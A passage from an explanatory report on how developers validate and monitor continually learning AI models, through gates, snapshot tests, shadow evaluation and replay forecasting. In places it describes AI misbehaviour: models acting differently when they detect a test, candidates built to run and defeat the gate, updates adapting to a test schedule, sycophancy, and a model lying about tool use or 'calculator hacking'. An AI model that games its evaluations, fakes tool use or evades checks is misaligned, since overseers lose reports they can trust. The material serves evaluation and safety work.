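$$m_r = \frac{8\,\alpha'}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta_r}.$$

The table uses a margin of $\gamma$ = 0.01 and ignores the small part of the budget reserved for the method's reference analysis. With these numbers and up to 65 scenarios, a good update has at least a 90% chance of passing.

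| Update | Allowed chance of a false pass | Datasets per scenario | If the update adds no false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 329 | 23,500 | 720 |
| 10 | 1 in 32,900 | 40,100 | 1,180 |
| 100 | 1 in 3.3 million | 56,800 | 1,640 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 329 million | 73,400 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 329 trillion | 123,400 | 3,480 |

The number of datasets required grows only with the logarithm of the update number. On a five-hour cycle, the 1,000th update comes after about seven months and the millionth after 570 years. As the last column shows, the validator can use far fewer datasets by running each candidate on the same datasets as a standard analysis whose error rate is already known to be low enough. This smaller number is enough if the candidate never makes a false claim that the standard analysis does not.

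Sun and colleagues tested the method on the drug analyst and on one that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. In each of 20 runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates. When every update went straight into use, error rates reached 0.098 for the drug analyst and 0.183 for the shopping analyst. Continual validation kept them at or below 0.045 and 0.044, respectively. The analysts' power, the chance of making a claim when it is true, reached 82% and 96% of what an ideal gate with near-perfect knowledge of each version's error rate achieved.

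In one run, the shopping analyst proposed checking the results every day and launching at the first success, which is the repeated checking warned against in section 1. The daily checks raised the proposal's error rate to 0.17, and the validator rejected it. The next proposal allowed an early launch only if the evidence was very strong, and it adjusted the threshold for the final day.

The theory favors continual validation over a fixed set of simulated studies more clearly than the experiments do. In the drug example, the fixed set approved versions above the 5% target in four of the 20 runs. It had no such failures in the shopping example, where it kept slightly more power than continual validation (98% of the ideal). The results differed because the fixed set included the scenarios where the harmful shopping updates went wrong, but not those where the harmful drug updates did. No version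 in either example copied stored answers. Ten updates are also too few to show how either method performs over hundreds, so the argument for using continual validation over a long series depends on the proof.

The proof depends on scenarios whose truth is known, because the validator can count false claims only if it built the data to make those claims false. A developer can do the same for some properties of a general-purpose model, for instance by generating programs with a planted bug and checking whether the model finds it. But nobody has a way to generate realistic conversations in which the right amount of sympathy is known, so the method could not have certified that GPT-4o was free of sycophancy.

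Sun and colleagues also assume that real cases resemble the simulated ones and that a version cannot tell the two apart. They tested the first assumption on 690 scenarios that the drug analyst's validator had not used, and it held up fairly well. The error rate was at most 5% in 666 scenarios and at most 5.8% in the other 24. The second assumption is more doubtful for language models, as Composer's behaviour in fake environments showed.

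Cost is another obstacle. In both experiments, fixed code made the final calculations, so the validator could usually check the decision rules without calling a language model. A coding agent can't be checked this way, and at the $0.44 per task used in section 2, one scenario would cost about $10,300 for the first update and $32,300 for the 1,000th. An analyst whose memory grows after each case also counts as a new version each time, so its memory has to stay frozen between validations. The same requirement rules out continuous weight updates.

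### A proof that no gate can do both

A single-author preprint from March 2026 appears to rule all this out. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite while letting through an unlimited number of good updates. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th candidate if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The two requirements are

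$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

Suppose the gate gives each candidate a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates overlap. To accept fewer unsafe candidates, the gate must require a higher score, which also rejects more safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that $\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$, where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is less than 1. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$ and the score distributions meet a technical condition on their tails, $\beta$ can be large enough that the right-hand side has a finite sum over all updates. The gate then accepts only a finite number of safe updates on average, after which the model effectively stops learning.

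Scrivens also calculates how many safe candidates a gate can accept over a limited series. If the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe candidates can accept at most 9% of safe ones. Over a million candidates, with a total risk of 1 (one expected false pass if every candidate were unsafe), the gate can accept at most 87 safe ones.

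Continual validation seems to contradict this. Its error budget shrinks in proportion to $1/r^2$, yet every update that is good by a fixed margin has a high chance of passing at any point in the series. Both results can be true because they make different assumptions about the evidence. Scrivens assumes that the score distributions for safe and unsafe candidates are the same at every step, so the evidence about each candidate is equally informative. In continual validation, the number of datasets grows. An error rate of 0.0352, which is good by the margin in the table, is about 7 standard deviations from one of 0.0452 at the first update and 13 at the 1,000th. The overlap between the score distributions for good and bad updates therefore shrinks fast enough to offset the shrinking error budget.

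An extension in the preprint's appendix lets the distributions change, but only if the difference between them stays below a fixed limit for all updates, which again excludes steadily growing evidence. Scrivens states the extension for every budget with a finite sum, but for a general budget the proof only bounds the number of good updates by a quantity that grows without limit. The main theorem also has an exception, which Scrivens acknowledges. If the budget shrinks very slowly, like $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a gate may meet both requirements even with fixed evidence. The calculation for a limited series covers that case, but it too uses one fixed pair of score distributions. Scrivens concludes that such gates must fail "under any architecture, training regime, or data availability", but the claim about data availability is too strong, because a gate can avoid the theorem's limit with more test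 data on each candidate.

The result applies to a gate that does the same amount of testing on every update, as most suites do. How soon it matters depends on the strength of the evidence. In section 2, a gate with 1,500 runs per version had a standard error of 1.8 points, so a harmless update and one that lowers the score by two points are only 1.1 standard deviations apart. If that gate's total risk is capped at 1 over a year of five-hour updates, it can accept about 28 of 1,752 harmless updates. By contrast, at the 100,000th update, after 57 years of five-hour updates, a gate that always drew 23,500 new datasets per scenario would still pass, for one scenario, more than half of the updates that are good by the margin in the table.

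Scrivens tested 18 gates in a companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The gates had to decide whether a changed controller with 240 parameters would steer a simulated robot into an obstacle, and none met both requirements. But most of them predicted this from the controller's weights or features of those weights. They also kept a roughly constant error rate, so their total risk was bound to grow. Two other kinds of gate, which ran the full simulation for each candidate, accepted no unsafe controllers and still accepted some good ones. These results are evidence against predicting safety from weights, but they provide little evidence about testing a model's behavior.

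Scrivens's own solution is to prove that an update is safe. If the original controller keeps a distance $m$ from every obstacle, and changing the weights by one unit can shift its path by at most $L$, then any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. The gate only has to measure the size of the change, and it makes no mistakes if $L$ is correct. Scrivens could calculate a guaranteed $L$ for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, $L$ was only an estimate, so safety was not guaranteed even though no violations were detected in 200 training steps. The proof also covers only the situations in which $m$ was measured, and $m$ has to be measured again once the weights have moved as far as the proof allows. Bounds on the total drift over several updates have the same problem.

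### Candidates that can run the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows, without using statistics, that no gate can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The paper treats models as computer programs and, for any proposed gate, constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code. The candidate gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a version that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A standard theorem in computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, and hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to find but does not remove it.

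A release gate does not need to accept every improvement, so this obstacle is weaker than it sounds. A gate that never accepts a bad update but misses some good ones is still useful, and the theorem permits it. Moser and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if the gate measures only what a candidate does within a time limit and considers a limited number of candidates. A candidate that tries to run the gate itself then gets no score, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. Ordinary test suites already work like this, and so does continual validation, which draws a finite number of datasets and has to finish running the candidate on each.

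But then the guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues give an example that does not depend on the candidate gaming the tests. A model can solve all 100 tasks in a suite, but too slowly for the limit, so it scores zero. The first update lets the model solve one task in time but breaks its ability to solve another. The score rises to 1, although the model can now solve only 99 tasks. After 50 such updates, the score is 50 and the model can solve only half the tasks. Comparing each version's score with the original's would not reveal this loss, because every updated version scores higher.

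Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the limit short for routine gates and occasionally running a much longer test. The longer test would count the slow successes, so it would detect the loss. They leave open how fast a model could decline between long tests if its updates adapt to the schedule.

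## Testing snapshots at intervals

A developer can also let a model keep learning while it serves users, and regularly test a copy of it. The number of tests then doesn't depend on the number of updates. At the $660 per run estimated in section 2, weekly testing costs about $34,000 a year, compared with $1.16 million for a gate every five hours. The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing* points out that testers need a dataset for every task the model has learned so far, so the cost can still grow.

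Testing snapshots at intervals costs less than testing every update, but users get every change before anyone has tested it. The harm from a bad change depends on how soon a test catches it and how completely the developer can undo it.

### How a snapshot test works

The developer first copies the live weights and everything else that affects the answers: the memory store, any adapters, the system prompt and the versions of the tools. These all have to be copied from the same moment, because combining today's weights with yesterday's memory would produce a system that no user ever had.

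The developer then switches off learning in the copy and runs the suite on it. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) suggests running the learner and the tester on separate processors, so that learning doesn't have to wait for the results. The time a test takes then limits how often the developer can test. Each result describes the model as it was when the developer copied it, and the live model may have changed since.

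If the copy passes, the developer stores it and lets learning continue. If the result is unclear, the developer can halt learning while people investigate, which stops any fault from growing but leaves it in place. If the copy clearly fails, the developer can roll the live model back to an earlier snapshot. This removes the fault, along with everything useful the model has learned since that snapshot.

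Rolling a model back requires restoring the training algorithm's data as well as the old weights. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of which tracks the direction of recent updates. If the developer restores only the weights, this average will push the first new updates partly in the direction of the faulty ones. In a typical setup, each weight takes 2 bytes, a more precise copy of it takes 4, and the two averages together take 8. A full snapshot of a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes up 98 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the weights alone, and a year of weekly snapshots takes up about 5 terabytes.

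If the faulty version of the model saved notes to its memory, those notes can bring the bad behaviour back even after the developer restores clean weights. Restoring the whole memory store to an earlier date would remove the notes, but it would also delete things that users have asked the assistant to remember since then. If each entry records which version of the model wrote it, the developer can remove only the suspect ones.

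The training data should carry the same label. Data gathered since the fault appeared partly reflects reactions to a faulty model, and training on it again could recreate the fault, much as GPT-5.5 picked up the goblins in its training examples. Rolling back the model also can't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Choosing when to test

The simplest way to schedule tests is by elapsed time. A weekly test is easy to staff and needs no information about what the model has learned, but a week of heavy learning gets the same amount of testing as a quiet one. Testing after a set number of updates follows the learning more closely, although an update on a million conversations counts the same as an update on a thousand.

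A trigger based on training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, takes the size of the updates into account. Anthropic adopted such a trigger in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it required a new assessment after "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". (Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods.) A fourfold increase is a sensible threshold for detecting a new generation of models, but far too coarse for a model that learns from use. If each day's updates used 0.1% of the original training compute, the model would take more than eight years to reach that threshold. The fine-tuning cases in section 1 suggest that much smaller amounts of training can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

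The developer can also test whenever a drift detector (see section 6) finds that the model's outputs have changed. This concentrates testing on periods when the outputs are changing, but the detector can miss changes on inputs it does not sample. A sensible rule is to test whenever any of these triggers fires, with a maximum time between tests.

Randomizing the test times also helps. If people use an assistant for work on weekdays and for other things at weekends, a test every Monday morning always examines the model at the same point in that cycle. Random timing also makes it harder for updates to adapt to the schedule, the problem Moser and colleagues left open in section 3.

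### How long a harmful change lasts

Suppose that a harmful change appears at a random time and stays until a test catches it. The developer tests every $T$ days, and each test catches the change with chance $d$, independently of the other tests. The first test comes $T/2$ days after the change, on average. It takes an average of $1/d$ tests to catch the change, so users wait through another $1/d - 1$ intervals after the first test. The expected exposure is

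$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Weekly tests with $d$ = 0.5 leave users exposed for 10.5 days on average. Cheaper daily tests with $d$ = 0.2 leave them exposed for 4.5 days, and a weekly test would have to catch 87.5% of such changes to match that. The chance that a change goes undetected for four weeks is about 6% with the weekly tests and 0.2% with the daily ones.

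Running the tests and undoing the change take additional time. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The same reasoning shows how many snapshots to keep. When a test catches a fault, the last snapshot that passed may also have it, because earlier tests can miss it. For a 99% chance of still having a clean snapshot, the developer needs to keep the previous 7 on the weekly schedule or the previous 21 on the daily schedule. Rerunning the failed items on the stored snapshots shows which of them have the fault.

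### Why the test items must rotate

The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault, which is usually untrue of a fixed suite. Suppose $d$ is 0.2 because the suite covers one fault in five. The first test catches the covered faults, and later tests catch none of the others. For a fault outside the suite, $d$ is 0 and the expected exposure is infinite, however often the developer runs the tests. Someone else has to notice the problem, as users did with the goblins.

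Even less extreme differences between faults can greatly increase the average exposure. Suppose each daily test has a 39% chance of catching any given fault in one half of the faults and a 1% chance for any given fault in the other half. The average chance is still 20%, but the average exposure is 51 days instead of 4.5 because the faults that are hard to catch last so long.

The remedy is to draw new items for each test from a large pool. If a share $q$ of the pool would reveal the fault, a test with $n$ random items catches it with chance

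$$d = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

For a fault that shows up on one item in 1,000, a test needs 223 items for $d$ = 0.2 and 693 for $d$ = 0.5. The daily schedule therefore uses 1,561 items a week, more than twice the weekly schedule's 693. Most of its advantage comes from the extra items. If the developer splits the 693 weekly items into seven daily tests of 99, the expected exposure falls only from 10.5 days to 10.1. Splitting helps more when the weekly test is very likely to catch the fault. With 5,000 items a week, it cuts the expected exposure from 3.5 days to 1.5.

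These figures assume that a single failed item is enough to expose the fault. That is reasonable if the model writes working malware, but not if it has become slightly worse at arithmetic. Rotation also cannot help if no item in the pool would reveal the fault, or if nobody checks the answers for it, so somebody has to keep adding new kinds of tests.

As with a new version of CursorBench, the developer should also run the new items on an older snapshot so that the scores can be compared. Slower, more thorough tests can show what the frequent ones miss. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, along with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those evaluations are valid.

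### The stability gap

Some faults disappear before the next test. De Lange and colleagues found this in small image classifiers that learned one task after another. The classifiers used experience replay, practising on stored examples from earlier tasks while learning a new one. Researchers normally tested such models only at the end of each task. When De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step, they found that performance on earlier tasks fell sharply just after a new task began, then partly or fully recovered. They called this the stability gap.

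In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits, two per task. The lowest accuracy measured on earlier digits, averaged over the tasks, was 73.0% with a test every step, 77.4% with a test every 10 steps and 91.3% with a test every 100 steps. Each task took about 500 steps, so even five tests per task missed most of the drop. On a set of photographs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, and in two of the five runs the tests every 100 steps completely missed one of these collapses.

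The gap was larger when the new task differed more from the old ones. In another experiment, each new task showed the same digits at a different angle. When the rotation between tasks increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the stored examples having little effect on the weights when a new task begins. The model already does well on those examples, so the new task determines the first updates almost alone. The stored examples produce large corrections only after those updates have damaged the old skills. Replay therefore works partly by having the model relearn what it has just lost.

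Language models show a similar pattern. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) describes models of several sizes that were trained further on medical text. Their scores on medical tasks fell before rising, even though their predictions of medical text improved throughout. A developer who tracked only those predictions would have missed the drop. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports an extreme case in models adapted to a new language, and notes that lost performance sometimes never returns. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls the gap "theoretically underexplained".

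All of this evidence comes from deliberate training on a new task or body of text. Judging by the experiment with rotated digits, the gap should be smaller for everyday requests, which usually change more gradually. A sudden change, such as the launch of a popular new programming tool, could still cause a drop. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls some of the training data could cause such a drop.

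Short drops in performance don't fit the exposure formula, which assumes that a fault lasts until a test catches it. A daily snapshot taken at a random time has only about a 4% chance of falling within an hour-long drop. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) points out that even momentary failures can be serious in safety-critical uses, and proposes a learning rule that makes the drops smaller. A release gate protects users more simply. In Cursor's loop, users never receive weights from the middle of a training run, so a drop that ends before the candidate is ready does not affect them.

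Scores can also move up and down without a new task. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) finds that test scores fluctuate between checkpoints of the same training run and that combining several checkpoints makes them steadier. A single bad snapshot may therefore be a poor reason for a rollback, unless the fault is dangerous. The developer can test the next snapshot or serve a model that combines several. But the combined model's scores are weak evidence of what users experience if they are getting the latest weights.

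### When Anthropic and OpenAI test again

Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that describe when they reassess their models. The frameworks mainly cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than ordinary regressions.

Anthropic's experience shows the trade-off between frequent and thorough testing. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). In terms of the formula, Anthropic accepted a larger $T$ to get a larger $d$. If a test run every three months catches a fault half the time, doubling the interval shortens the average exposure only if the better test catches it more than 80% of the time.

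The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, with capability and alignment evaluations for each. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The same applies if it finds that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

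The regular reports would cover a public model that had been learning since the last report, but the trigger for public models fits continual learning poorly because it requires a new deployment, and a model that learns in place may never have one. The trigger also requires greater capability, so a model like CodeBot in section 1 would not set it off just by refusing less. If Risk Reports were the only check and each caught a fault half the time, the average exposure would be between four and a half and nine months. Anthropic also tests models before release and monitors them in use, so this is an upper-end illustration, not an estimate of its actual exposure.

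According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI measures the most dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment" and can re-evaluate an assessment if new data surfaces. The company still used the framework's thresholds in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said the company was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

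OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It says only that risk assessment "may" happen after deployment. It also treats the capabilities found in one round of testing as a minimum, because better tools and prompts can reveal more later.

The most useful part for a model that keeps learning is the record OpenAI makes when it accepts a model's risks. The record explains why the risks are acceptable and lists "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A developer could make those conditions measurable, such as a set number of updates or a refusal rate below 99%, and each would then trigger a new test.

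### Updates that customers don't know about

Many companies build products on a model that another company hosts. Their software sends requests to a fixed address, and the provider can change the model behind it without changing the address or the version name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call these silent updates. They cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. (That measure can also fall if the model wraps correct code in extra text, but software that expects plain code will still break.)

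Anthropic reported three bugs in 2025, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 and another that inserted stray characters into the output. A snapshot test of the weights alone could not have caught either of these, because the faults were in the systems that served the model. Snapshot tests should therefore use the same serving software as the live model, and testers should also send some of the test items to the live service.

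*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists "instability under change" as one of six risks for such products. A product can pass its tests and then get worse because the provider updated the model or someone edited the documents it uses, even though its own code hasn't changed.

Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer specify what its product needs from the model and group the tests by type of risk. For example, a coding product might require at least 95% of its database code to pass, all structured data to have the right format, and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a better overall score from hiding a failure in one area. If a threshold fails, the customer changes its prompts, revises its workflow or switches to a fallback model, and then tests again.

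Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Structured data varied more between models than database or login code did. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day, which they take as a sign that the model had silently changed. But a function that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row, so the result could easily be luck. They acknowledge that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, and that nobody knows how many runs are enough.

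The check that Chishti and colleagues call a gate can block an update only when the customer chooses whether to adopt it. When the provider changes the model behind a fixed address, the check can only warn the customer of a problem after the update is live. The customer also doesn't know how many updates the provider has made or how much compute they used, so only elapsed time and measured drift can trigger a test. And without the weights, the customer cannot take a snapshot or roll one back. A provider can solve this by offering fixed, dated versions, but if its model learns continuously, it has to store the snapshots and keep serving them.

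## Shadow evaluation on sampled live traffic

In shadow evaluation, an updated model processes copies of real requests while users see only the current model's answers. A provider, unlike its customers, can run this test on requests from all its users. It doesn't have to guess what people will ask, and a bad update harms nobody during the test.

### From a request to a release decision

Suppose a company's support assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, and the company wants to test a candidate on 10,000 of them. It first samples requests at random from the traffic that the candidate would serve. If it chose only conversations that ended in complaints, the results would describe only those. Software then removes names, account numbers and other personal data. Both models receive the same input, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any retrieved documents. The user gets the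 incumbent's answer, and the company stores the candidate's. (The incumbent's live answer used the original request, so a strict comparison also runs the incumbent on the cleaned copy.)

The comparison depends on the kind of output. If the assistant sorts requests by department, the company can count the requests that the two models sort differently. For assistants that can also act, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) suggests comparing the type of outcome: whether each version answers, abstains, passes the case to a person or authorises an action. The paper notes that this misses a change in the content of an answer when the type stays the same. For written answers, a person or another model has to score the answers from both versions.

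The company then decides whether the candidate passes. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that route tasks between models and tools, recommends setting the criteria, such as a minimum success rate and a maximum response time, before the test. It also recommends reporting results separately for each type of work.

If a model learns from use, the developer also has to keep part of the traffic out of training. Requests may later become training data, and a candidate may do unusually well on a conversation it has trained on. The guarantees that Usama and Qadir prove require test inputs that nobody used to train or select the update.

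The developer can copy requests to the candidate as they arrive, which engineers call live mirroring, or store conversations and replay them later. Mirroring uses current traffic and can expose faults that depend on timing. In a case study of robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests caught 60% of the detected regressions and shadow operation caught the other 40%. Isolated tests found none of the faults in how a candidate retried failed actions, because those faults appeared only under live timing.

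Replay is easier to scale. A developer can run a candidate on a million old conversations as fast as the hardware allows, and can test several candidates on the same conversations. But users' habits may have changed, along with the web pages and files that the original answers used. Reusing the same conversations for many candidates also creates the problem from section 3, where the test results shape the next update.

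Neither form lets the candidate affect users, whereas an A/B test does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that safety-critical systems start with shadow operation and move to a limited release once the developer has bounded the risk. Zhou suggests a similar order for language models in clinical and research software, with rules for stopping the limited release written in advance.

### What agreement between two models proves

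Scoring 10,000 pairs of answers by hand is expensive. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the work with a method called DISCERN. It relies on the fact that when two models give the same answer, neither is worse.

Suppose the two versions of the support assistant sort 80 of the 10,000 requests differently. Even if the candidate is wrong and the incumbent right on all 80, the candidate's accuracy on the sample is only 0.8 points lower. The company knows this without checking any answers. More generally, let $\rho$ be the share of requests on which the models disagree, $B$ the largest loss that one answer can cause, and $\Delta$ the candidate's average loss minus the incumbent's. Then

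$$|\Delta| \le B\rho.$$

DISCERN first counts disagreements on unlabelled traffic and computes an anytime-valid upper bound on $\rho$. If $B$ times that bound is below the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements with the correct answers. If they label a quarter of them, each labelled one counts four times, which keeps the estimate of $\Delta$ right on average. The update passes when an upper bound on $\Delta$ falls below $\varepsilon$, and DISCERN raises an alarm when a lower bound on $\Delta$ rises above zero.

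Evaluators can use another model to prioritize disagreements for human labelling. Poor prioritization wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected and selection doesn't depend on the correct answer. Labelling a request because the user complained would break the second condition.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models. Of these, 715 were pairs of small classifiers that used fixed features of texts, documents or images. The other 70 were pairs of language models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which Balachandran fine-tuned with LoRA adapters to identify sentiment or news topics. Some updates were harmless, such as retraining with a different random seed, and others were deliberately damaging, such as training on wrong labels. The correct answers were already known, so Balachandran could replay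 more than 14,000 streams of requests and check every verdict.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed too often for that, the audits needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled request. In the main set of 4,290 streams, the bounds excluded the true difference once, a miscoverage rate of 0.0002, well below the 0.05 the method allows. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 streams where accuracy fell by at least two points, after a median of 964 requests. It raised none for updates that were no worse than the incumbent.

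The 56% is probably too optimistic for language models. Most of the harmless updates changed almost nothing, with median disagreement rates of at most 0.05%, but disagreement reached 31% among the language-model pairs. Usama and Qadir examined ten public fine-tunes of larger models and found that they changed 6–14% of decisions. At a one-point tolerance, the number of labels DISCERN needed was about 20,000 times the disagreement rate $\rho$. If that relationship holds for these fine-tunes, certifying one would take 1,200 to 2,800 labels, assuming it was good enough to pass. A company could collect that many for a monthly update, but a loop that updates the model every five hours would need at least two million labels a year.

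DISCERN can cover an unlimited series of updates with the shrinking error budget from section 3. Balachandran says this rules out bio-creep, but the guarantee covers only false verdicts, so the developer still needs section 3's comparisons with older versions.

The method also requires identical outputs to have identical losses. That holds for classification, exact-match answers and filled-in forms. An extension covers losses that change smoothly with a model's numerical score. The theory doesn't cover open-ended chat, because the loss depends on someone's judgment of the text, and Balachandran claims no guarantee for it.

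### When a model disagrees with itself

Some disagreement has nothing to do with the update. As section 1 mentioned, even an unchanged model changes some of its answers when its requests are batched differently. Usama and Qadir call the share of answers that change this way the "self-disagreement floor", because a test that counts raw disagreements can't certify any smaller rate of change. The floor depends heavily on the type of output.

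| Type of output | Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72 billion parameters | 0.44% |
| Multiple choice | 7 and 8 billion parameters | 0.71% and 0.95% |
| Multiple choice | 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Short factual answers | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 4.6–5.9% in substance |
| Final answers to maths problems | 1.5 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| Open-ended chat | Main models tested | 11–21% in substance |

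The floor can take up most of a tight tolerance. Suppose a tester wants to show, without labels, that an update changed fewer than 1% of decisions. With the betting bound from section 1, the test would need about 20,000 requests to pass even an unchanged model if the model's floor were 0.71%, and almost 900,000 if it were 0.95%.

Most of these accidental changes happen when the model scores two options almost equally. Usama and Qadir set a minimum gap between the top two options, which was met by 96.5% of requests for one of the two main models and 92.4% for the other. Above that gap, self-disagreement fell to 0.04% and 0.01%, respectively. But real updates also tend to change close decisions, so ignoring close decisions hides some of the changes an update causes.

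For chat, the developer can run the incumbent twice on the same requests and use the difference as a baseline. If the two runs differ in substance on 15% of requests, a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 17% may have changed very little. The baseline helps interpret the candidate's results but doesn't provide a certificate, and none of the updated models that Usama and Qadir tested earned one on open-ended chat.

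A low disagreement rate is also the wrong target for an update meant to change the model's decisions. One update taught a model to file science and technology news under business. News classification made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of those decisions. Those changes alone amounted to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total disagreement would have rejected the update. The developer can label the disagreements, as DISCERN does, or declare before training which inputs the update is meant to affect and exclude them from the count (section 7).

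### How well replay predicts behaviour after release

For chat, a developer can count specific faults instead of disagreements. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers described evaluations built from production traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a fuller version of the method, which replays old conversations using a new model to predict how often it will misbehave after release.

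In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample a user's message from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep everything up to that message and delete what followed. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

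Researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about using tools. Across the releases they studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

Replay was especially good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while the difficult prompts did so 7 times. Replay also forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for the previous model, and the real rate was 207.

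But some forecasts were badly wrong. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference between the replayed and real rates would come mostly from the testing setup. They found that the setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was differences between the test and production software, and say they have since fixed those differences.

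A simpler forecast was hard to beat. Guessing that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did better on 9 of the 20 types, and the researchers' planned statistical test found no advantage for replay overall. Replay won 8 of 11 comparisons when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of 9 when it changed less. This matters for a model that updates every few hours, since a single small update will rarely change a rate that much. Replay may be more useful for comparing today's model with last month's. (The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis also date from after the model's release, although nobody on the team had yet looked at the real rates.)

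Mirroring runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same requests, which avoids one source of error that affects replay. A developer who compares the candidate's misbehaviour rate this week with the incumbent's rate last month may mistake a change in the traffic for a change in the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during a deployment complicate that comparison.

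Audits of replayed conversations can also find faults that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the analysis.

### Whether models can tell that it is a test

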